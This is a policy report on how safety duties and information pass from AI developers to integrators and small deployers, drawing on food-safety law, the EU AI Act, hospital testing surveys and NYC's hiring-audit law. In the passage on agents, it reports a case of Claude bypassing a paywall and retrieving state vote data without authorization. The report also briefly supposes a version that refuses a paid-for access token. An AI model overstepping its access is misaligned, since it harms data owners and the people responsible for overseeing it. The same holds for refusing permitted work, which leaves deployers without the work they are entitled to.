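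The three laws do little for the recruitment agency, however. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could fully comply with its framework even if an integrator used the developer's model in a program that ranked candidates unfairly. The framework would not help the agency decide whether to trust the ranking.

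## Whether deployers get the information and control they need

Under the Codex Alimentarius, a food business that finds a hazard asks whether it can control the hazard at the step where it appears and, if not, whether a later step could remove it. If no step can, the business must change the product or process so that one can, and then repeat the hazard analysis.

For example, the café can kill *Salmonella* by cooking the chicken, but it has to buy different chicken to avoid a drug residue that survives cooking.

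The same questions apply to AI, except that different companies are responsible for different steps. A deployer that cannot control a hazard needs the integrator or the developer to control it. If neither does, the deployer has to narrow its use of the product or stop using it.

### Where control is possible

The table applies the rule to six hazards.

| Hazard | Who can detect it | Who can reduce it | At what point |
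|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making weapons | Developer, with specialist testers | Developer | In training, and by filtering requests and answers |
| Harmful actions by an agent (a system that carries out tasks itself) | Developer in tests; deployer in the logs, if somebody reads them | Developer, integrator and deployer | In training; when setting what the agent can access; when approving its actions |
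| Bias in a hiring tool | Integrator with results from many clients; a very large employer | Integrator, sometimes with the developer's help | When designing and testing the ranking |
| Wrong answers about local rules | Deployer that knows the rules | Integrator and deployer | When connecting the product to an official source and keeping that source current |
| Staff entering confidential records | Deployer | Deployer and integrator | In office rules; in settings for storing data |
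| An update that changes the answers | Developer, which knows about the update; integrator or deployer, by testing again | Developer and integrator | Before release; when choosing which version to run |

Deployers have the least control over the first hazard. Suppose a town council runs a chatbot about recycling and somebody asks it how to make a nerve agent. An official who reads the transcript may recognise the request as dangerous but probably can't judge whether the answer would work. The council cannot retrain the model. It can limit the chatbot to certain topics, but a determined user may get around the limit.

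The developer is better placed to foresee misuse. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that developers can foresee generic risks, such as help with malware or chemical weapons, even when they don't know who will use the model. Food businesses have a similar responsibility for known misuse. Codex Alimentarius gives the example of a soup mix that customers are supposed to cook but often stir into a cold dip. The manufacturer has to consider that use in its hazard analysis.

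Responsibility for agents is harder to assign to one firm. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, October 2026) reported that Anthropic was using its own model, Claude, to collect public data for a statistics project. Without being asked, Claude requested an access token from a Georgia state website and retrieved vote counts that the state normally charges for. Anthropic said that Claude had not touched individual voter records and that the company had since added measures to block such actions, according to *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

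Anthropic was both developer and deployer here, so the people who learned of the problem worked for the company that could fix it. A small research firm running the same agent might notice an odd log entry and could then cut off the agent's internet access, but that would also stop the data collection the firm wanted the agent for.

Deployers are better placed than developers to catch errors about local rules. American election rules vary between states and localities, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out, so a county clerk will spot a wrong deadline that a developer's staff could easily miss. If the product lets the clerk supply the county's own documents, the clerk can also help correct the error.

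Small firms can therefore manage some of these hazards themselves, but they depend on other companies to manage several others. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) similarly concluded that some small British businesses that sell AI services to the public will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Brown argued that these businesses need information from their suppliers and a way to report problems to whichever supplier can fix them.

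### What EU law makes suppliers pass on

The EU AI Act requires information to be passed down the supply chain in two stages. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must give integrators up-to-date documentation so that they can understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the integrator, must give deployers clear instructions for use that they can understand. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, the input data it needs and how people should oversee it.

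This would help the 30-person recruitment agency, which would not have to work out for itself when the ranking becomes unreliable, provided the integrator knows and writes it down. But the integrator can only pass on what it has learned from the developer or its own tests. Teichmann notes that the integrator's risk assessment draws on the developer's documentation, so something the developer leaves out can also be missing from the agency's instructions.

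The minimum contents of the developer's documentation are fairly basic. Annex XII of the Act includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input format, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not expressly list safety test results, although an integrator could argue that it needs some of them to understand the model's limitations.

Some firms also fall outside these rules. A restaurant's ordering system is not normally high-risk, so its integrator does not have to give the restaurant Article 13 instructions, even if staff start using it for allergy questions. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the Article 53(1)(b) documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

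An integrator building a high-risk product also has a right under Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will provide. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how an integrator that downloads a free model from a website would get the developer to sign such an agreement.

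In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) found a larger gap in what firms must tell each other after something goes wrong. They wrote it for CERRE, a European think tank, in a project whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft.

Suppose the recruitment agency discovers that its program has been rejecting women who took maternity leave. A breach of discrimination law can count as a serious incident, so the agency must tell the integrator and then the authorities. The integrator must investigate and correct the fault. According to Meyers and colleagues, if the integrator traces the fault to the developer's model, the Act doesn't oblige it to tell the developer. If the developer finds out anyway, it has no specific duty to warn the other integrators that use its model. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI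 Office and national authorities, while developers of other general-purpose models have no specific duty to report them to anyone.

A second agency, using a competitor's program built on the same model, could therefore go on rejecting women for the same reason. This won't always happen, because the integrator has good reason to contact the developer to get the model fixed, and the authorities may circulate a warning. But the second agency has no right to be told about the fault.

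Food businesses have a more direct system. Under the Codex Alimentarius, producers should mark every container so that a customer can identify the batch, and should have procedures for removing unsafe food quickly. A producer that recalls one product because of an immediate health risk should also check others made under similar conditions. The equivalent in AI would be to check every product built on the faulty model, which requires a list of those products.

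### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which together make many of the models integrators use, averaged 36.

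| Area | Points available | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing and other resources used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
| Use of the model and protections for users | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

The average fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the method changed. Stanford HAI notes that this edition was the first to change the criteria. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated, with seven submitting their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents.

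The score is also only a rough guide to what a deployer needs. A clinic doesn't need to know how much water the developer used in training or how it organises its staff, even though both count towards the total. It would care much more about known risks, protections for business customers and whether the developer publishes a log of changes. Companies scored highest on average in the third row of the table, which includes many of the points about use and protection, but they still earned only about half the available points there.

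Developers disclosed many test results, but usually not enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A clinic that reads "92% accurate" on a website therefore can't tell whether the model had already seen the questions. If it had, the score may reflect memorization, and the model could do much worse on the clinic's own patients.

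In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that mainly sell to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the others for information about how they built their models. Business customers may be demanding this information. But all four also prepared their own reports, which tends to raise a company's score, so some of the difference may come from the effort they put into the index.

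Because the index covers only public information, it may understate how much information a large customer can get. A bank can make test results a condition of a contract, but the recruitment agency will probably have to accept the standard terms and whatever information is on the website.

### The developer's interface and the consumer's chatbot

Integrators usually connect their products to a model through a developer interface (API). Members of the public use the model through the developer's own website or app, where the developer may have added instructions, filters or web search. A deployer who has tried the consumer version can easily assume that a product built on the same model will behave the same way.

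Before the November 2026 US elections, the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

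*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an article for NPR, the American public broadcaster, reports Anthropic's response to a nonprofit's test of Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web version.

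If Anthropic is right, a county election office that buys a chatbot built on the developer interface could get worse answers than a voter using Claude's website. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards made little difference to these questions, and voters on the website were poorly protected too. The results don't settle the disagreement, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that protections can differ between the two versions.

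Web search is probably one such protection. When Anthropic tested its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on questions about the midterms, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, and Anthropic relied on those searches to keep answers current. A search doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but without one the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may predate this year's deadlines. On a developer interface, the integrator typically has to turn search on. An integrator could leave it off to save money, or because nobody thought about elections. The county office would see only the chatbot's confident answers, so it might not know that search was off.

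Developers have drawn the same distinction before. In January 2024, journalists and researchers gathered about 50 experts to test five models through developer interfaces, and the experts rated half the answers to voters' questions as inaccurate, according to an essay in the Las Vegas Sun. Meta objected that its model in the test, Llama 2, was for developers. When the company put the same questions to its consumer product, most answers directed users to authoritative sources, CBS News reported. A Meta spokesman said developers building on its model should read a guide to responsible use, but he was not sure whether the guide mentioned elections, according to Fortune (2024).

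Meta's defence may have been fair to its consumer product, but anyone building a voter-information service still had to supply protections that Meta had already built for its own users. The guide they had to work from may not have covered the subject.

Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports a similar difference at OpenAI, found in a follow-up test. When asked where to vote in a Philadelphia postal district, ChatGPT gave a government website, whereas the developer version had earlier sent users to an unofficial one. The tests were some weeks apart and OpenAI knew about the first, so it may have fixed the answer in between.

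Public tests of consumer chatbots may therefore not show deployers how their own products will perform. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), for instance, tested the default consumer models of six developers on questions about voting in individual states. A county office could reuse the questions, but it would have to test the product it was buying with them.

### Exposure scenarios in chemicals law

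REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has a more detailed system for passing safety information to small firms. A company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must assess the substance's safety. If it is hazardous, the company must also write exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions for using it safely. The company attaches the relevant scenarios to the safety data sheet it sends to customers. A furniture workshop that buys a solvent might learn that staff can spray it for up to four hours a day if extraction is running and they wear a particular type of glove.

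Annex XII of the AI Act mostly requires developers to describe the model, while an exposure scenario describes a use. The workshop has to check that its own use matches the scenario, rather than work out from the solvent's chemistry what ventilation it needs. If it doesn't match, the workshop can change how it works, ask the supplier to cover the new use, or, in many cases, carry out its own safety assessment.

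REACH also requires users to tell the supplier if they have reason to think that the recommended measures are inadequate. AI deployers have a comparable duty only for high-risk systems, and their reports do not have to reach the developer.

The documents have been hard to use. In its 2018 review of REACH, the European Commission called for better and more workable safety data sheets, with information aimed more closely at the people who use them. The review doesn't show how many small workshops understood or followed their exposure scenarios. The British caterers who copied out a council checklist are a reason to doubt that receiving a correct document is enough.

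A developer would also struggle to write a scenario for every use of a general-purpose model, but an integrator could more easily write them for a single product. For the CV program, the integrator might specify which languages and types of job it has tested, how many rankings a recruiter should check, and when to stop using the program. Article 13 already requires much of this information for high-risk systems, so the agency's protection will depend on how specific the integrator is.

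### When the model changes

Even if a deployer has good instructions and has tested its product, the instructions and test results may no longer apply after the developer updates the model. Codex Alimentarius requires a food business to review its plan whenever a significant change, such as a new ingredient, could affect the hazards. A new model is at least as significant a change, but the deployer may not know about it, because the integrator can switch to a newer model without changing the product's name or appearance.

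Retesting a system after an update can take a lot of work. Suppose a county office asks its chatbot 50 typical questions and finds one wrong answer, an error rate of 2%. Then an update triples the true rate to 6%. If the office asks another 50 questions, it has about a one-in-five chance of finding no more than one error and concluding that the chatbot had not gotten worse. With 200 questions, the chance of finding an error rate of 2% or less falls below 1%. But at two minutes per answer, checking 200 answers takes almost seven hours, and the office would have to do it after every update.

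Integrators can often avoid unexpected changes in a model's behavior by choosing a fixed version, at least until the developer retires it. This gives them time to test the replacement, but they keep the old version's faults in the meantime. If a developer trains a new version not to bypass paywalls, for instance, an integrator that stays on the old one goes without that improvement. Switching at once is also risky, because a version that is more cautious about access tokens may refuse to use even one that the deployer has paid for.

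A version number doesn't identify everything that matters either. The integrator may rewrite its instructions to the model or turn off web search without changing the model. Colorado's new law will require deployers to record which version of a system they used. For deployers to be able to explain a bad decision from that record, the integrator would need to give each of these changes a new version number and tell the deployer.

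The AI Act requires developers to keep their documentation for integrators up to date, but Article 53 sets no notice period before an update takes effect. REACH is stricter. A supplier that learns of a new hazard must update the safety data sheet without delay and send it to everyone who bought the substance in the previous 12 months. The furniture workshop should therefore hear about a newly discovered danger in a solvent it bought last spring, while a restaurant may learn from a customer that its allergy chatbot has changed.

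## What AI deployers have managed to do so far

A deployer can make up for some of the information it lacks by testing a product on its own cases. The best evidence on how many deployers do this comes from a national survey of American hospitals in 2023 and 2024.

### Hospitals that test their own models

Many hospitals use models that predict, for example, how likely a patient is to deteriorate or be readmitted. A model that works well in a city teaching hospital may do badly in a rural one, where the patients are different. A hospital can test a model's accuracy locally by running it on its own patients from last year and comparing the predictions with what happened. It can test for bias by checking whether the model makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than others.

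Nong and colleagues, in *Health Affairs*, analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or developed their own models (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). Nong and colleagues suggest that developing a model takes much the same expertise as testing one. But 24% of the hospitals using models got them only from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

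These figures seem to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which uses that definition, reports almost the same results for 2023, 62.6% for accuracy and 45% for bias. Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models raises the figures to 80% and 73%. Most hospitals had therefore tested at least one model for bias, but many had left others untested.

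By 2024, 70.7% of hospitals using these models had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 56.9% for bias. But the improvement was uneven:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a health system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
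| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |

Belonging to a hospital system mattered much more than size. In 2024 the largest hospitals were only 9 percentage points ahead of the smallest on accuracy, while system members were 35 points ahead of independent hospitals. A small hospital in a system can presumably use the system's analysts or rely on a test the system ran for all its members. Similarly, the Irish food manufacturers that had a HACCP team did well whether they were large or fairly small.

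The gap between system members and independent hospitals in testing models for accuracy also grew, from 22 percentage points to 35. This could have happened without any independent hospital stopping its tests. The share of independent hospitals using predictive models rose from 31% to 37%, and the new users may have bought a model before they had anyone to test it. Different hospitals also answered the survey each year.

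These findings are based on hospitals' own reports, usually from their head of IT, and only about half of the hospitals answered in 2024. The survey asked whether a hospital had evaluated its models on its own data, but not how, so a "yes" could mean three months of testing or an afternoon. Walker and colleagues checked British food businesses' answers on site, but nobody did this for the hospitals, so the true rate of useful testing is probably lower than the survey suggests.

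A very small hospital may also have too few patients for a good test. Suppose a model is advertised as catching 80% of sepsis cases, and a remote hospital had 30 cases last year. Even if the advertised rate is accurate, chance alone could easily put the hospital's measured rate anywhere from about 65% to 95%. If six of the 30 patients belonged to an ethnic minority, the hospital could learn almost nothing about bias. The 30-person recruitment agency also has too few candidates for a good test, and hiring a statistician would not solve this problem for either organization.

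Hospitals also seem to have misjudged which models needed testing. They were more likely to test models that predict inpatients' health than models that automate billing. Nong and colleagues think this may reflect a mistaken belief that administrative tools carry less risk. Some British caterers similarly misjudged the risk of their food.

### Generative AI in hospitals

Since then, hospitals have taken up generative AI, which is harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of the 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey used it, up from 32% a year earlier. Another 25% had planned in 2024 to adopt it within a year, so hospitals moved much faster than they had expected. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was a program that listens to an appointment and writes the doctor's notes.

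A hospital can score a readmission model automatically, because its records show which patients came back. To score a note-writing program, somebody has to compare the notes with what the doctor and patient said. If that takes 15 minutes per appointment, checking 200 notes would take a clinician 50 hours. Hospitals that used AI used it for an average of about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey, and each use can go wrong in its own way.

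Hospitals also depend more on outside suppliers for generative AI than for predictive AI. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers. Some 29% had developed some themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals using predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, for instance by writing instructions for it. If expertise in building models explains why some hospitals test them, we should expect less local testing of generative tools than of predictive ones.

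### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Hospitals have mostly tested models by choice, but New York City requires employers to do a form of testing under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The employer has these duties even if it leases the tool from another company, as most do.

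The audit is much narrower than a hazard analysis. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects candidates of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

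In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked employers' compliance with the law about five months after it took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues took hundreds of hours and had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track job applicants. That software often, but not always, includes automated screening, so many of the companies without an audit may not have needed one.

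### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two companies lease the same program for ranking CVs. One interviews the top 20 candidates based on the ranking alone. The other tells its recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor, with less weight than work experience. Only the first company needs an audit, although a busy recruiter at the second may also consider only the top 20.

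Each employer decides for itself which description fits and doesn't have to disclose its decision. When students found no audit on a company's website, the company might have been breaking the law. But it might also have had no such tool, judged that its tool fell outside the law, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices to candidates by email or post. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice breaks the law.

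Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so nobody can tell from the 5% figure whether most covered employers obey it. If the law covered a tenth of them, or 39, the 18 that posted audits would put the compliance rate at 46%. If it covered six in ten, or 235, the rate would be 8%.

British food inspectors could more easily correct an owner who thought the duty didn't apply, because anyone can see that a café serves food. A New York employer can make the same mistake, or pretend to, for years without anyone correcting it.

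Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. An employer that puts the chance of that fine at 1% faces an expected cost of $5,475. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help somebody bring one. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the firm risks a small penalty if it doesn't plan, while what it learns from planning could be expensive.

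The published results look good, with 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results decided not to post them.

Even a published ratio can mislead if the auditor doesn't know the sex or ethnicity of many applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 8 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, then 53 of 140 women advanced, and the ratio falls to 0.76. This is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could have ratios below 0.8 after allowing for missing data. They also criticised audits that used test data or combined results in ways a reader could not follow.

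More expertise would not solve all of these employers' problems. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors typically can't see how the tool works or what data was used to train it, because these belong to the vendor. The city put the duty on employers partly because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

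Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies from published lists of employers with audits, so these employers had at least tried to comply in public. The department had mostly accepted documents that a closer reader would have questioned. The 17 violations were only potential, though, and the city had not investigated them all.

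Unlike the meat inspectors, who lacked scientific training, New York's department could have drawn on relevant experts in the city's technology office and a workbook it had written for its investigators. According to the Comptroller, the department consulted neither when it reviewed the 32 companies.

The department mainly waited for complaints, and received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

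A better hotline would help, but probably not much. A customer with food poisoning knows that something is wrong and may suspect a particular dish. But a woman rejected by a hiring program usually sees only a polite email, and can't tell whether the program treated other women the same way. If the employer didn't post a notice, she may not know that it used a program.

The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department did have that power.

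Enforcement may be getting stricter. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools, which suggests it thinks some don't have one.

### How cities buy and assess AI

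Public bodies deploy AI too, and New York City has had trouble keeping track of the tools it uses. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, Route Fifty, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the state Comptroller found the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on governing its use of AI. The article also reports that the city relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting by agencies or just more use of AI.

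A city can't analyse the hazards of an AI program if it doesn't know its housing office is using it. New York has a chief technology officer and a technology office to work on this, but most towns don't.

A city that buys AI can ask the vendor for information before it signs the contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with city employees, treats purchasing as an important point of control, although cities buy AI using practices that predate it. Purchasing officers who know how to compare prices and delivery dates now also have to judge products such as software that screens CVs or recognises the sound of gunshots.

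Some agencies use a factsheet, a form on which the vendor describes its own product. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports interviews with agency staff about how they would evaluate one, how long it would take, which parts were hard to understand and who had the expertise to help. A factsheet might give a city some of the information it lacks, but the vendor filling it in is also trying to make a sale. Staff who can't test the product have little to compare the vendor's answers with, just as the officer in Bridgend had little beyond the manager's word about training and cleaning.

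### Testing with specialist help in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's media and technology regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to give deployers the expertise they lacked. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. The pairs tested products already in use, which is closer to what a deployer needs than a general score for the underlying model.

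The pilot had 17 deployers from ten industries and 16 testing firms, almost one firm per deployer, according to PR Newswire. Even with that much help, the work still depended on human experts. The organisers found them essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, Singapore EDB reports.

Testing the restaurant's allergy chatbot, for example, requires both a testing firm's knowledge of how chatbots fail and the restaurant's knowledge of its own food. The firm can write a program that asks the chatbot a thousand questions about allergens, but somebody at the restaurant has to supply the right answers, including that the cook finishes the noodles with sesame oil. Somebody then has to decide whether three wrong answers in a thousand are acceptable, and what to do if they aren't.

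The pilot shows that deployers and testers can do useful work when somebody brings them together. But deployers who volunteer to let outsiders test their products are probably more capable than most, so the pilot does not show that an ordinary restaurant could take part. Most of the small food firms that volunteered for HACCP guidance at Salford University never finished.

The regulator used what it learned to write a voluntary starter kit for testing. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit's first version covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and deliberate attacks on the system. A restaurant could use most of that, but a recruitment agency would find less about its main worry, whether the program ranks some groups of candidates unfairly. The foundation also planned to continue the pairing in another form, such as an "assurance clinic".

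### The missing small businesses

These studies mostly describe organisations far larger than a café. Even a remote hospital with 25 beds has somebody responsible for IT who can fill in a survey. The low rates of testing at independent hospitals suggest that smaller organisations would do worse, but we can't work out from them how much worse, or whether a dental practice with six staff tests its software at all.

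The closest thing to evidence about the 30-person recruitment agency is in a footnote. Local Law 144 covers employment agencies as well as employers, but Wright and colleagues found no audits from any agency. For the reasons above, this doesn't prove that agencies were breaking the law, but it means nobody can use audits to learn how agencies manage.

When small and medium-sized firms told the European Commission about their difficulties with the AI Act, most of the duties they described had not yet taken effect. A firm that has never tried to monitor a system for bias may not know how hard it is.

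Most AI deployers have no equivalent of a food inspector, which may be the largest difference between AI and food safety. Council officers visited British caterers every year or so, but nobody visits a restaurant to inspect its chatbot. Small deployers therefore lack the advice that caterers relied on, and researchers have no inspection files to compare with what owners say.

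## How duties on downstream firms change the developer's behaviour

Duties on deployers and integrators also affect the developer, which has less reason to make a product safe if it expects its customers to do so. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a safety rule could leave a product less safe than it would be with no rule. Laufer's article in Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that every restaurant has to do a final one.

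### Two firms and a safety floor

The game has two players. A developer trains an AI model and brings it to a safety level, b0. A downstream firm, such as a company that makes note-taking software for doctors, then raises safety to b1. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes, so the second half of an improvement costs three times as much as the first half. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue, r × b1. If the developer's share is d, their payoffs are:

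Developer: d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

Downstream firm: (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

In this example, c0, c1 and r all equal 1, and the two firms split the revenue equally, so d = 0.5. The downstream firm moves last. Whatever safety level the developer reached, the downstream firm improves it by 0.25, the point where a little more safety would cost as much as it brings in. The developer makes the same calculation and also stops at 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns (0.5 × 0.5) − 0.25² = 0.1875.

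Now a regulator bars the downstream firm from selling any product with a safety level below 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the developer can now invest nothing and leave the downstream firm to do all the work. The downstream firm would earn (0.5 × 0.4) − 0.4² = 0.04, more than it would earn by leaving the market, so it complies. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, slightly more than before. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

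With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. If the floor were below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its investment. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety, because it is at least as high as the level the firms would have reached anyway.

The table compares this rule with others. Laufer and colleagues work out the cases with no rule and with floors on both firms. The other rows follow from their formulas.

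| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer earns | Downstream firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 for the developer | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| 1 for the downstream firm | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

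In this example, a strict floor on the downstream firm alone makes the product as safe as floors on both firms would. But the developer then invests only enough to stop the downstream firm from quitting and keeps all the profit, leaving the downstream firm no money to cover a mistake. Adding a floor on the developer protects the downstream firm from this.

Both firms earn more with the two floors than with no rules, but a private agreement to meet those levels would fail because the developer has to invest first. Once it has invested 0.5, the downstream firm can stop at 0.75 instead of 1 and earn 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it won't make the investment. Floors on both firms solve the problem because each firm knows that the other has to meet its floor.

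### A downstream firm with low capacity

Laufer and colleagues do not study firms that lack capacity, but a higher c1 can represent one, since the same improvement costs more in a firm without expertise. The figures for this case extend their model and do not come from their papers. Keep everything else the same and raise c1 from 1 to 4:

| | c1 = 1 | c1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final safety level without rules | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
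| Downstream floors that lower safety | 0.375 to 0.5 | about 0.19 to 0.3125 |
| Largest fall in safety | 25% | about 39% |

The range of harmful floors is about as wide as before, but the product can lose a larger share of its safety, and the downstream firm loses more. With a floor of 0.25, the developer cuts its own safety level from 0.25 to about 0.07. The downstream firm has to add about 0.18 instead of 0.06, which costs it eight times as much, and its payoff falls from 0.14 to zero.

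Floors of 0.3 for the developer and 0.4 for the downstream firm still raise safety to 0.4 and make both firms better off. But the floors of 0.5 and 1 that suited a more capable downstream firm would leave this one with nothing and the developer slightly worse off than without rules. A regulator would therefore need to know something about downstream firms' capacity before setting the floors, and a single level for every firm would suit some much better than others.

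### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The published version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026), adds performance as a second thing that firms can invest in. It proves that in every game of this type where the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance, some weak floor will backfire. But it describes these as "existence results" and acknowledges that the range of harmful floors can be narrow. A legislator can't tell from the proof whether a particular law falls inside that range.

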